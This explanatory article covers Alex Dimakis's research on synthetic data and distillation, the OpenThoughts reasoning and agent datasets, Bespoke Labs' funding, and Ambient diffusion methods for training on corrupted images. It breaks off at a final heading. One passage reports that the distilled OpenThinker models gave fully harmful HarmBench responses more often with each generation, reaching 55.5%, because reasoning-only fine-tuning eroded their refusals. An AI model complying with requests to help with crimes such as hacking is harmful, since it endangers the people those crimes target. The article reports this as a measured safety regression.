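# Alex Dimakis on synthetic data, distillation and training on model outputs

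## Dimakis's case for small open models trained on curated data

Alex Dimakis is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Bespoke Labs, a company that produces training data and practice environments for AI models. Much of his recent work concerns how good a small language model can become when it is trained on examples from a larger one. He is optimistic, provided the examples are well chosen. He also wants those examples to be public, but most AI companies don't release theirs.

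Dimakis studied at the National Technical University of Athens and earned his doctorate at Berkeley. The biography for his 2024 talk *GenAI and Datacomp* lists his fields as information theory, coding theory and machine learning. At the time of the talk, he was a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, where he directed the Center for Generative AI and co-directed the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning, a national research institute.

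### Synthetic data, distillation and reasoning traces

Synthetic data is training data that a model produced, rather than data that people wrote or collected. Examples include a model's caption for a photograph and its worked solution to a maths problem.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* traces the idea to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Oriol Vinyals. They wanted to compress a bulky group of image classifiers into a single model, and they noticed that a plain label leaves out useful information. A teacher might give a picture a 30% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. These probabilities show that dogs look more like cats than like cars, which the label "dog" does not. The student therefore learns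 to match all of the teacher's probabilities. In one common form, training minimises −Σ p(k) log q(k), where p(k) is the teacher's probability for option k and q(k) is the student's.

That method needs access to the teacher's internal probabilities. Dimakis's work mostly relies on a cruder one, in which researchers put questions to the teacher, keep the text it writes, and train the student to reproduce that text. The training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of an existing model on example answers. For a question x and an answer made of word-pieces y(1), y(2) and so on, SFT minimises −Σ log q(y(t) | x, y(1)…y(t−1)), which makes each next piece of the example more probable. People still call this distillation, though Sebastian Raschka, who writes the newsletter Ahead of AI, points out that it is not distillation in the traditional sense.

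The SFT formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so the student learns to reproduce wrong answers as readily as right ones. Most of the argument for curating the data starts from this problem. Curation covers choosing, mixing, filtering and generating the examples.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Dimakis gave an early illustration of why the steps matter in an August 2023 post, one of several that SuperX, a site that profiles accounts on X, reproduces. He was relaying a talk by the language researcher Yejin Choi. GPT-4, asked for 237 × 757, had answered 179,289, and it got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. Letting it write out intermediate work raised that to 92%. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples still left it at 55%. Those models are long out of date, but the gap between 59%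 and 92% came from the written steps alone. A training record for the same sum might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | What is 237 × 757? |
| Reasoning trace | 237 × 700 = 165,900. 237 × 57 = 11,850 + 1,659 = 13,509. Together that makes 179,409. Check with remainders after dividing by 9: 237 leaves 3 and 757 leaves 1, so the product should leave 3. 179,409 leaves 3. |
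| Answer | 179,409 |

A curator can recompute this product and throw the record out if the answer is wrong. It is harder to decide whether the dataset needs another multiplication problem, or whether this one is too easy to teach anything. For a legal summary or an essay, even checking correctness is difficult.

Open weights are also different from open data. When a developer publishes a model's weights, its learned parameters, anyone can run and modify the model. But others can see what the model learned from, or rebuild it with changes, only if the developer publishes the training data too. Many "open" models come with weights but no data, and one of them prompted the most active phase of Dimakis's campaign.

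### The argument as Dimakis has made it

The 2024 talk, given before the boom in reasoning models, was about DataComp, a project that built what Dimakis called the largest public multimodal dataset in academia (images paired with text). Machine learning researchers have traditionally taken a dataset as given and competed to build a better model for it. In DataComp, the model stays fixed and researchers compete to select the best training set from a large pool. Dimakis concluded that dataset quality deserves more emphasis than model architecture. He also said that data cleaning, once a chore for junior researchers, is now a research problem in its own right because people train AI models to do it.

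Synthetic data was a small part of the talk. Dimakis recommended it to academics as a field "ripe" for exploration and gave the example of adding improved captions to real images, which combines real and generated data. He also complained that legal and privacy problems increasingly hinder data sharing in industry, which makes it harder to fine-tune, specialise or distil models.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, along with a family of small models distilled from it. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek had R1 generate about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and ran plain SFT on existing open models from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek did not train the small models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and receives a reward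 for good ones.

Dimakis reacted within a day or so, writing on SuperX that "small models can reason very very well with correct distillation post-training". He noted that the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat Claude and the 405-billion-parameter Llama on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. He added, with a sad face, that DeepSeek had apparently not released the datasets, and that "we need to catch up".

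The result is striking, but it is weaker evidence for curation than it seems. The Claude and Llama models of the time had not been trained this way on long reasoning traces, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of such traces. It doesn't show whether choosing them carefully made a difference. AIME problems also have short numerical answers, which makes them close to the easiest possible case for filtering.

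The same month, in a thread titled "AI monoliths vs Unix Philosophy", Dimakis made the broader case for small specialised models over one giant model that does everything. The Unix philosophy, an old rule from operating system design, is to write programs that each do one thing well and connect them. Software engineers like it because they can test, repair or replace one part without touching the rest. Bespoke Labs' early releases fit this approach. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, surveyed them and lists models for reading charts, checking statements against documents, and solving maths and coding puzzles, mostly with 7 billion parameters and each trained on curated synthetic data.

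Open Thoughts, a project that Bespoke Labs leads with university researchers from the DataComp community, was a response to DeepSeek not releasing its datasets. Dimakis opened his launch post by asking what would be possible with the data behind R1. According to the joint statement, Bespoke Labs' *Launching the Open Thoughts Project*, recent models had shown that a few hundred thousand reasoning demonstrations are enough to improve a language model substantially, and R1 had made such demonstrations cheap to produce. But the datasets and the methods for generating them were still closed, and researchers had barely begun to compare the options. The project released a first dataset of about 114,000 examples, scaled up from Bespoke Labs' earlier 17,000-example Stratos dataset, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the new dataset.

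In June 2024, Dimakis discussed whether a student can be better than the material it learns from, in a post on SuperX about a chess experiment. Other researchers had trained a language model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and the model played at about 1500. Dimakis wrote that people had given him information-theoretic arguments that this should be impossible, and that he had been "thinking along the same lines" as the paper's explanation, which is averaging. Suppose three players each choose correctly between two moves 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is then right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time. A model trained on many players' games learns the mixture of their moves, so if it always plays the most likely move, it is in effect taking a majority vote.

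Dimakis also relayed the paper's conditions that the data be diverse enough and that the model be sampled carefully. The diversity condition is hard to meet when distilling from a single teacher. If the teacher answers the same question many times, its random errors will partly cancel, but its consistent misconceptions will remain because it repeats them in every answer. The chess result is therefore good evidence that a student can outdo a crowd of varied sources, but much weaker evidence that it can outdo a single teacher.

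He has been less positive about model output in other settings. In September 2024 he complained on X that GPT's verbose style was in every paper and draft he read, and that earlier students made grammar mistakes but "had their own voice". He was writing about people, not training data, so the remark is hard to read as a position on model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when successive models train on earlier models' outputs.

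By May 2025 his attention had partly shifted to reinforcement learning. Another post on SuperX describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on a single maths question thousands of times. At each step the model made eight attempts and got a reward for correct answers, and its scores on other maths problems went up. Dimakis observed that SFT on one question and its solution would just have made the model memorise the answer. He and his colleagues had seen something similar when they trained agents on half of a tool-use test and their scores on the other half also improved. He concluded that current reinforcement learning must be "extremely inefficient", rather than that data hardly matters, since a human student gets nothing from a tenth pass over the same homework.

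The project has since moved, like the field, from maths problems to agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026), which has Dimakis among its fifty authors, starts from much the same complaint as the 2025 launch, that little is publicly known about how to curate training data for broadly capable agents.

### Three claims that can come apart

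Dimakis tends to make these points together, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

The most testable claim in Dimakis's case is that curation matters more than people assume. Testing it requires experiments like DataComp, in which researchers train the same base model on the same number of examples with the same computing budget, change only how they choose the data, and test on questions that appear in none of the datasets. Such experiments could show that curation matters, but showing that it matters more than people assume also requires comparing its gains with those from spending the same money on a larger student model, longer training or reinforcement learning.

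The claim that small models suffice for many tasks is harder to evaluate because so much depends on the tasks. Results on competition maths are little guide to performance in customer support. A good test would compare the error rates and full costs of a specialised model with those of the best general model available at the time, across a broad sample of real jobs. The specialised model's costs should include building the dataset and redoing the work when better base models appear.

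The evidence so far is mostly anecdote and intuition. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* cites practitioners' reports that specialised models did 10 to 30 percentage points better on well-defined tasks, and that one classifier with a few hundred million parameters matched a model about ten times larger. It treats most business uses as narrow: classification, extraction, forecasting and repeatable workflows. Miessler (2026), in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, doubts that they are narrow. Miessler thinks that even labelling an email well usually takes far more than one area of expertise, and expects general models to get cheaper. The disagreement is about how often a job that looks narrow includes a case that is not. Average accuracy on a tidy test set does not measure this, so a comparison of specialised and general models has to include unusual cases.

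The Unix analogy also obscures that a distilled specialist needs a strong teacher, and the strong teachers are the monoliths. Small models may well replace giant ones in daily use, but this recipe still needs giant models to train the small ones.

Whether the data should be public is partly a judgement about how science ought to work, which benchmarks cannot settle. But the claim that openness speeds up progress is a factual one. If it is true, outside groups should be finding faults in the released datasets and building better ones sooner than they would have with published weights alone. Publishing the data also has drawbacks, since someone may own the questions and the developer of the teacher model may object to the use of its answers. Quanta Magazine mentions the allegation that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's o1 without permission, and a public dataset invites the same kind of dispute.

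The claims about curation and openness are in tension. If a model's quality depends on well-chosen data, a company that has such data has a strong reason to keep it private.

### Bespoke Labs and its 40 million dollars

Dimakis has a financial stake in much of this. He founded Bespoke Labs in 2024 with Mahesh Sathiamoorthy, its chief executive. In July 2026 the company announced that it had raised $40 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI post-training startup Bespoke Labs raises $40M in funding* (2026) reports that $31.75 million came from a main round led by the venture firm Wing VC and $8.25 million from an earlier round. The backers include Google DeepMind chief scientist Jeff Dean and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

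Bespoke Labs raised the $40M for a somewhat different product from the small specialist models of 2025. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, describes how the company now builds simulated companies in which agents can practise, complete with codebases, logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads. IntuitionLabs calls this a pivot, but in its funding announcement Bespoke Labs presents it as continuity, saying it has worked on data curation and environments side by side for the past two years. That claim has some merit, since an environment also produces training examples. The agent generates the attempts, and the simulated company supplies the tasks and a means of checking the results. In a 2026 talk, *Data and Environment Curation for Post-training LLMs*, Sathiamoorthy calls high-quality synthetic data and reinforcement learning environments the main bottlenecks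 in training reliable agents. Dimakis, his co-founder, has not put it so strongly in his own posts.

Dimakis's commercial interest is clearest in his claim about curation, because Bespoke Labs sells curation. His interest in promoting small models has become less clear. The company's announced customers include frontier laboratories as well as ordinary businesses, so it now stands to earn money from improving the monolithic models that his thread argued against. Open data is the only part of the case where his commercial interest partly diverges from his public position, because publishing a dataset advertises the company's skill but also gives away something it could have charged for.

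## How the reasoning distillation recipes work and what they achieved

Dimakis's claim about curation has more evidence than his other claims, and much of that evidence comes from experiments he helped run. Between January and June 2025, he and his collaborators released four generations of reasoning datasets and models trained on them. Their methods for choosing questions and answers changed a lot from one release to the next.

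### Sky-T1 and the 450-dollar model

The recipe began with NovaSky, another team at Berkeley. NovaSky's January 2025 blog post, *Sky-T1*, introduced a 32-billion-parameter model that roughly matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on maths and coding tests. NovaSky trained the student, an ordinary chat model called Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on outputs from the teacher, an open-weights reasoning model called QwQ-32B-Preview. Both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

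NovaSky chose problems with known solutions, had QwQ attempt them and discarded the wrong attempts. A program checked maths by comparing the final answer with the known one, and checked code by running the tests that came with the problem. This left about 17,000 examples, most of them maths. On one set of coding problems, the program initially marked about 25% of QwQ's answers correct. It looked for code only in the last block of each answer, and most of the answers it rejected had correct code elsewhere. After GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the answers in a standard format, more than 90% passed.

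Writing about Sky-T1 on X, Dimakis asked whether such a result was impossible without distilling a bigger model. In one sense Sky-T1 was already a counterexample, because its teacher, QwQ, is the same size. But QwQ could write long reasoning traces, which are hard to find elsewhere. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) searched a large web crawl for text resembling such traces in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, a later paper that Dimakis helped to coordinate. Even the closest matches looked nothing like them, and one was a textbook answer about the price of snacks. So this kind of fine-tuning needs a teacher that already reasons at length, though not necessarily a bigger one.

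Dimakis also said the dataset cost $450. NovaSky says $450 was the cost of training, which meant renting eight Nvidia H100 chips for 19 hours. That figure excludes the cost of generating the answers and of failed attempts. In one failed attempt, NovaSky added coding examples to a maths dataset, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 43.3% to 36.7%. Using harder problems in both subjects brought the score back up. The team concluded that the mixture of data matters, but on a 30-problem test the fall amounts to two problems. It also found that student models with 7 or 14 billion parameters improved only modestly and often repeated themselves.

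### Bespoke-Stratos

NovaSky had published its data and code, so Bespoke Labs could build on them within about two weeks. *Bespoke-Stratos* describes a dataset the same size as NovaSky's, with the newly released DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. Sky-T1's program for checking maths answers extracted them by matching patterns in the text, and it often failed to recognise correct ones. Bespoke Labs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead, which raised the share of solutions it could keep from 25% to 73%.

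These were the results for the 32-billion-parameter student, in per cent. The figures for R1 are DeepSeek's own.

| Test | Bespoke-Stratos-32B | Sky-T1-32B | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 79.8 |
| MATH500 (school and competition maths) | 93.0 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 89.8 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 71.1 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 72.2 | – |
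| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 58.1 | 56.8 | 75.2 | 61.1 | 71.5 |

The student trained with the new recipe scored 20 points higher than Sky-T1 on AIME but only about one point higher on GPQA Diamond, where it was still 17 points behind o1-preview. This is probably because GPQA questions require a lot of scientific knowledge. A few thousand worked maths and coding problems can teach a model to reason at greater length, but they teach it very little about subjects like chemistry.

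Dimakis's release posts compare the project's models with "DeepSeek-R1-32B", meaning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rather than the much larger R1. DeepSeek made the distilled model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on about 800,000 examples. The comparison is therefore between students of R1 of the same size and model family. On AIME 2024, Bespoke-Stratos-32B scored 3 points below DeepSeek's distilled model but more than 16 below R1.

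Bespoke Labs stressed that it had almost reached DeepSeek's distilled model with 47 times fewer examples. The gap was much larger with a 7-billion-parameter student. Bespoke-Stratos-7B scored 20.0% on AIME 2024, double the score of the model it started from, but DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 43.3% in Bespoke Labs' own test and 55.5% in DeepSeek's. Bespoke-Stratos-7B also did slightly worse than the model it started from on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems. Its 20.0% on AIME was probably a little high by chance, since Guha and colleagues later averaged ten runs of the problems and got 14.3% for the same model.

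### More data, and a surprise about checking it

For OpenThoughts-114K, the team had R1 answer 173,000 questions, then removed about a third of the examples because their answers failed a check. The remaining 114,000 were 89,000 maths problems, 20,000 coding problems, and a few thousand science questions and puzzles. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* reported that a model trained on this data had "almost closed" the gap with DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. Training took 2,880 H100-hours, about 19 times as many as Sky-T1 took.

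The team also released the 173,000 unchecked examples and trained models on them, so the results can be compared with those from the checked data. A 32B student averaged 64.5% across maths, code and science after training on the smaller, checked set, against 62.1% after training on the unchecked set. A 7B student did better with the unchecked data, averaging 45.0% against 41.9%. SFT copies mistakes too, so one would expect checking to help at both sizes. The 7B student may have gained more from the extra examples, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of volume from that of correctness.

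OpenThoughts2-1M increased the volume of data further. The team tested 26 sources of questions and combined 600,000 checked maths examples from another open project, OpenR1, with unchecked material. According to Guha and colleagues, the resulting OpenThinker2-32B was the first model trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's distilled 32B model on standard benchmarks. That had been the project's goal at launch.

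### OpenThoughts3, step by step

Each of these releases changed several things at once, so nobody could say which changes had mattered. For OpenThoughts3, released in June 2025, the team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out. In a typical experiment, it built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and measured the result on eight maths, coding and science benchmarks. The team varied one step of the recipe at a time and carried the winning option over to the next step. The answers for each dataset cost about $300. The team deleted training questions that closely resembled test questions, and it kept four benchmarks, including AIME 2025, out of the experiments until the recipe was final.

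This is close to an ideal test of whether curation matters. Its main weakness is that the steps may interact. For example, the team chose its question sources with R1 as the teacher, then switched to a different teacher at the end. Testing every combination would have been impractical.

To choose where the questions should come from, the team compared 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of maths and 14 of science. The best coding source beat the worst by 17 points on average. It made little difference whether a person or a model had written the questions. Training on one set of maths questions written by a language model led to a score of 58.8% on maths benchmarks, compared with 58.5% for a collection of human-written competition problems.

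Using one or two good question sources worked better than mixing many. Student models trained on the two best coding sources averaged 41.3%, against 36.4% for those trained on the best sixteen. But each added source ranked lower than the ones before it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of worse questions.

Filtering for hard questions improved scores by roughly 4 to 6 points over a random selection in maths and code. For code, the team asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each question's difficulty. For maths and science, it had a model answer each question and kept the questions with the longest answers. Marten (2025) explained in *OpenThoughts*, a talk given on the day of the release, that answer length is a poor guide to difficulty in code because even an easy program can run to many lines.

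**The final recipe samples 16 answers to each question from the teacher.** At a fixed dataset size, this brings little or no benefit. In Marten's rounded example, 1,875 questions answered 16 times did about as well as 30,000 questions answered once. Repeated sampling helps because good questions are scarce, and it can make a dataset 16 times larger without new ones.

**Filtering the answers.** The team generated 63,200 answers and filtered them down to 31,600. In maths, a student trained on a random half of the answers scored 41.6% on average, while one trained on the half chosen with GPT's verification scored 40.0%. Some filters helped in code and science, but no more than training on all 63,200 answers, so the team dropped the step. Marten guesses that an attempt at a hard problem can contain useful reasoning even if its final answer is wrong. That is plausible, because the final answer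 is a tiny part of a trace that runs to thousands of words. But all these experiments used a 7B student, and the earlier 32B student did benefit from checking.

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, by 1.9 points when the data was code and 2.6 when it was maths. R1 was only slightly stronger on Guha and colleagues' benchmarks, averaging 65.3% to QwQ's 64.2%, and QwQ was ahead on AIME and LiveCodeBench. They nevertheless present the result as a weaker model beating a stronger one. Nobody has shown why QwQ taught better, though Marten suggests the length or formatting of its traces. Length certainly matters to some degree, since the student's average score halved when the team cut the self-reflection out of 12,000 traces, shrinking them from about 11,600 tokens (word-pieces) to 330.

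The last step is to train the student with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and Marten told his audience that nothing about it was special. The student learns to think for longer because the training examples contain long thinking.

### From 17,000 examples to 1.2 million

The team then scaled the recipe up to 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them maths. Generating the answers took 22,000 H100-hours. Training the 7B student took 25,000 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, compared with 152 H100-hours for the much larger Sky-T1. The scores of the four generations of 7B models, in per cent, were:

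| Model | Training examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

This table shows that 17,000 examples are not enough, at least for small students. The early hope that they might be came from results mostly on contest maths, with 32B models that start out with more ability.

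Data quality also mattered. The last generation gained almost 15 points on AIME 2025 with only a fifth more data. When Guha and colleagues trained the same student on just 100,000 of the OpenThoughts3 examples, it scored 41.0%, about 16 points above the model trained on OpenThoughts-114K and slightly above the one trained on a million OpenThoughts2 examples. Adding the remaining 1.1 million examples raised the score by another 12 points. Better data, including a better teacher, therefore helped at least as much as a twelvefold increase in volume. This is the best evidence for Dimakis's view of curation.

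Averaged over twelve benchmarks, OpenThinker3-7B beat DeepSeek's distilled 7B model by 12.4 points and the next best open-data model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B, by 2.1. The second margin is small given how much scores can vary with the measurement method. In another of the team's tests, one 7B model scored 31.3% or 44.0% on AIME 2025, depending on which program extracted its final answers.

Some abilities did not improve. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, OpenThinker3-7B scored 10.2%, below the 12.7% of the model it started from. Its teacher, QwQ, scored only 10.3%, so OpenThinker3-7B had little to learn from it. The distilled models were also brittle. When Guha and colleagues gave them variations of a simple puzzle with the same structure, OpenThinker-32B was almost always right on some versions and almost always wrong on another.

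Safety got worse with each generation. The original Qwen model gave a fully harmful response to 14.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a test built around crimes such as hacking. The figure was 36.8% for OpenThinker-7B, 42.8% for OpenThinker2-7B and 55.5% for OpenThinker3-7B. OpenThinker3-7B had no safety examples in its training data, and fine-tuning on reasoning alone eroded the refusals that Qwen had trained into the original model. The team recommends that anyone who reuses the recipe add safety data.

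### Agents, and small open models in 2026

The models compared in the 2025 scores are long out of date, and OpenThoughts now works on agents. In December 2025 it released *OpenThinker-Agent-v1*, a model for work at the command line and in software repositories, together with its training data. Raoof and colleagues published the full study in June 2026.

Raoof and colleagues repeated the OpenThoughts3 approach using examples that record an agent's whole attempt at a task, including the commands it ran and their results. They ran more than 100 experiments, most with 10,000 examples and a student model with 8 billion parameters. The source of the tasks again mattered most. Across 95 ways of obtaining tasks, the student's success rate at fixing real software bugs ranged from 0% to 32%.

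The finding that a stronger model is not necessarily a better teacher also held up, with better evidence than before. GPT-5.3-Codex was clearly the strongest of five candidate teachers at these tasks, yet its students averaged 11.9%, while those of four open-weight models averaged between 16% and 19%. The paper doesn't establish why.

Repeated sampling, in which the teacher attempts the same tasks many times, worked less well. It stopped helping somewhere above 31,600 examples, apparently because there were too few tasks. One of the four sources, a forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos, supplied only 997 tasks. After a language model rewrote these into more than 21,000 variants, scores kept rising up to 100,000 examples. Yet the same kind of rewriting had not helped in the 10,000-example experiments. This is a warning about the whole method, including its use in OpenThoughts3, because it uses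 small experiments to choose a recipe for large datasets.

The final 32B model averaged 44.8% on seven agent benchmarks, up from 22.8% for Qwen3-32B, the model it started from. The best earlier open-data model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-32B, scored 40.9% after training on more than twice as many examples. The final model solved 54.0% of the real software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified but only 26.2% of the harder command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Raoof and colleagues call it the best open-data model of up to 32 billion parameters, but only among models built on Qwen3 or earlier. Other groups had already moved to the newer Qwen3.5. As of mid-2026, small models trained on public data could do a useful share of routine software work but failed at about three-quarters of difficult terminal tasks.

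Reinforcement learning is starting to supplement distillation in this work. Sathiamoorthy says that most of the gains came from SFT, with smaller ones from reinforcement learning at the end. Reinforcement learning contributed more in Raoof and colleagues' 8B experiments, where a student trained on 10,000 SFT examples and 5,000 reinforcement learning tasks averaged 27.9%, slightly more than one trained on 100,000 SFT examples. But reinforcement learning barely improved a model that had not gone through SFT first, so the teacher's examples were still necessary.

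There is little evidence from outside the benchmarks. Sathiamoorthy describes a model that Bespoke Labs trained for Credit Karma, a personal finance company, to explain why the company recommends a particular credit card. After simple fine-tuning, the model cited a 0% interest rate for cards that charged more, because many of the example explanations mentioned that rate. Bespoke Labs added tags to the examples to direct the model towards the form of an explanation and away from specific numbers. Sathiamoorthy reports that the final model was faster and followed the compliance rules better, but gives no measurements.

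## How the Ambient methods learn from corrupted and generated data

In the reasoning datasets, each example is either included or excluded, and the student learns from every included example in the same way. In earlier work, mostly on images, Dimakis and his collaborators instead kept the damaged examples and changed how the model trains on them. Their central finding is that a model can learn what clean images look like without ever seeing one, as long as researchers know what kind of damage occurred.

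### Diffusion models

Most of this work uses diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. To train one, researchers add random noise to every pixel of an image x(0), which gives x(t) = x(0) + σ(t)z, where z is drawn from the standard bell curve and σ(t) sets the noise level. A network h then learns to guess the original by minimising ‖h(x(t), t) − x(0)‖². Many clean images could have produced the same very noisy one, so the guess with the smallest expected error is a blurry weighted average of them.

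To generate a new image, a program starts from pure noise, moves a small step towards the network's guess, and repeats this with less and less noise. The early steps determine the overall layout, and the later ones fill in fine detail.

The training formula needs the clean image x(0). In medical scanning and astronomy, researchers often don't have it.

### AmbientGAN: damage the fakes too

The first paper in the series, *AmbientGAN* (Bora, Price and Dimakis, 2018), used an older kind of model, the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers had only damaged versions of the real images, so they damaged the generator's images in the same way, for example by blacking out random pixels, and had the discriminator compare these with the damaged real images.

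Learning from damaged images works if only one distribution of clean images could have produced them. Suppose each image is a single pixel, an unknown share q of the images are white, and the camera turns a white pixel black 95% of the time. White then appears in 0.05q of the photographs, so if 2% of them are white, q must be 40%. We can't tell which black photographs were originally white, but we can recover the overall share. Bora and colleagues proved that the same holds for full-sized images with randomly blocked pixels, and for some combinations of blur and noise.

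The proof is little help in estimating how much data is enough. With half the pixels blocked, its bound on the number of samples grows at least fourfold with each additional pixel, making it impossibly large for a photograph. In practice the method needed far fewer samples, presumably because neighbouring pixels are closely related. It produced good-looking faces when trained on photographs with 95% of their pixels missing. Filling in the missing pixels first and then training an ordinary GAN on the repaired photographs worked much less well.

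Knowing the type of damage is essential. In one experiment, the model received only two one-dimensional projections of each handwritten digit, a bit like shadows. When it also received the angles of the projections, it scored 8.12 on a measure of image quality, close to the 8.99 of a GAN trained on whole images. Without the angles it scored 4.18, because it could not determine which way up the digits should be.

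### Ambient Diffusion: hide a little more

*Ambient Diffusion* (Daras, Shah and colleagues, 2023), which Dimakis co-authored, extended the idea to diffusion models. A diffusion model has no discriminator and learns by comparing its prediction with the clean image. If training images have missing pixels, comparing only the surviving ones doesn't penalize the model for errors in the gaps.

The solution is to delete a few more pixels. If 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image survive, Daras and colleagues hide two of them, give the model the other 18, and score its predictions on all 20. The model cannot distinguish the two hidden pixels from the 80 that were already missing, so it does best by predicting every pixel well. The researchers compare this to an exam in which the teacher grades only some of the questions and the students don't know which.

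The loss is ½ E‖A(h(Ã, Ãx(t), t) − x(0))‖², where E is the average over the training data, A is the mask that keeps the 20 surviving pixels, and Ã is the mask that keeps the 18 visible ones. The formula includes x(0), but A removes every pixel of it that the researchers don't have.

The proof requires the average of AᵀA, for any given Ã, to be full rank. For missing pixels, this means every pixel must have some chance of counting towards the score. In the example, two of the 82 pixels hidden from the model count, so each hidden pixel has about a 2.4% chance. A camera with a permanently dead pixel would break the condition, because no image in the dataset would record the correct value for that pixel.

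The results below use Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better.

| Pixels missing from the training images | Celebrity faces (CelebA-HQ) | Animal faces (AFHQ) | Small everyday images (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.26 | 2.41 | 1.85 |
| 20% | 4.18 | 4.47 | 11.70 |
| 60% | 6.08 | 10.11 | 28.88 |
| 80% | 11.19 | 16.78 | 46.27 |
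| 90% | 25.53 | 41.00 | – |

Image quality on celebrity faces stayed high until more than half the pixels were missing. On CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, quality dropped sharply with 20% missing. The method still beat AmbientGAN on CIFAR-10 at every level of corruption, but with 90% of pixels missing it learned only a rough version of the clean distribution.

Part of the loss comes from a gap in the theory. The proof covers the model's guess from a masked image, but generating new images requires a guess from an unmasked one. Daras and colleagues used the masked-image guess instead.

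A model that is mediocre at generating images can still be good at repairing them. In *Ambient Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, which Dimakis also co-authored, Aali, Kumar and colleagues (2024) reconstructed animal faces from limited numbers of measurements. A model trained on clean images did better with more than about 1,000 measurements. With fewer, models trained on damaged images did better, although they were worse at generating images from scratch. Aali and colleagues found the same pattern in MRI scans, where complete data can be slow or impossible to collect. They know of no theory that explains this pattern.

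### Noisy images, and a second motive

Ambient Diffusion could not handle images that were themselves noisy. Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024), in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, solved this for Gaussian noise of a known strength σ(t_n). They add further noise to each available image x(t_n) to get a noisier one, x(t), and train the network to minimise

‖α h(x(t), t) + (1 − α) x(t) − x(t_n)‖², with α = (σ(t)² − σ(t_n)²) / σ(t)².

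If σ(t_n) = 1 and σ(t) = 2, then α = (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Suppose a pixel has the value 5 in the available image and 9 after the extra noise, and the network predicts a clean value of 4. This implies that 5 of the 9 units are noise. A quarter of the total noise variance was already in the available image, so on average a quarter of those 5 units, or 1.25, was too. The pixel's expected value in the available image is therefore 4 + 1.25 = 5.25, which matches the formula's result of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 9. The actual value is 5, so the error is 0.25.

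Calculating this error doesn't require the true clean value, yet the network that minimises it over the whole distribution makes the same guesses as one trained on clean images. The proof uses Tweedie's formula, which links the best guess to the shape of the noisy distribution. It applies the formula twice, once treating x(t) as a clean image plus a lot of noise and once as an available image plus a little noise.

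Adding noise cannot train the network for noise levels below σ(t_n). For those levels, the researchers add a consistency requirement that the network's prediction equal the average of its predictions after the generation process has run slightly further. When the predictions at the higher levels are correct, only the correct solution meets this requirement.

The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, on noisy photographs of faces. Without the consistency requirement, its images became blurrier as the training noise increased. With it, the FID at the lower two of three noise levels stayed close to that of a model fine-tuned on clean faces. Stable Diffusion XL had already trained on a huge number of ordinary images, so this is not a pure test of learning without clean data. The consistency step also slows training, and preliminary experiments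 with fewer than 100 images failed.

This work also aims to stop image generators from memorising their training data, because memorisation raises privacy and copyright problems. Daras and colleagues blanked out whole faces and large objects in pictures from a public web collection that Stable Diffusion XL had very probably trained on. The model sometimes restored the missing parts almost pixel for pixel.

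A model trained only on damaged pictures has less to copy. In the *Ambient Diffusion* paper, Daras and colleagues fine-tuned another image generator on 3,000 celebrity faces. Ordinary fine-tuning often produced near-copies of the training photographs. When the researchers deleted 80% of the pixels before fine-tuning, they found no near-copies. The method does not formally guarantee privacy, and it lowers image quality. In the table above, the same amount of damage more than tripled the FID for celebrity faces.

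### Treating synthetic images as corrupted real ones

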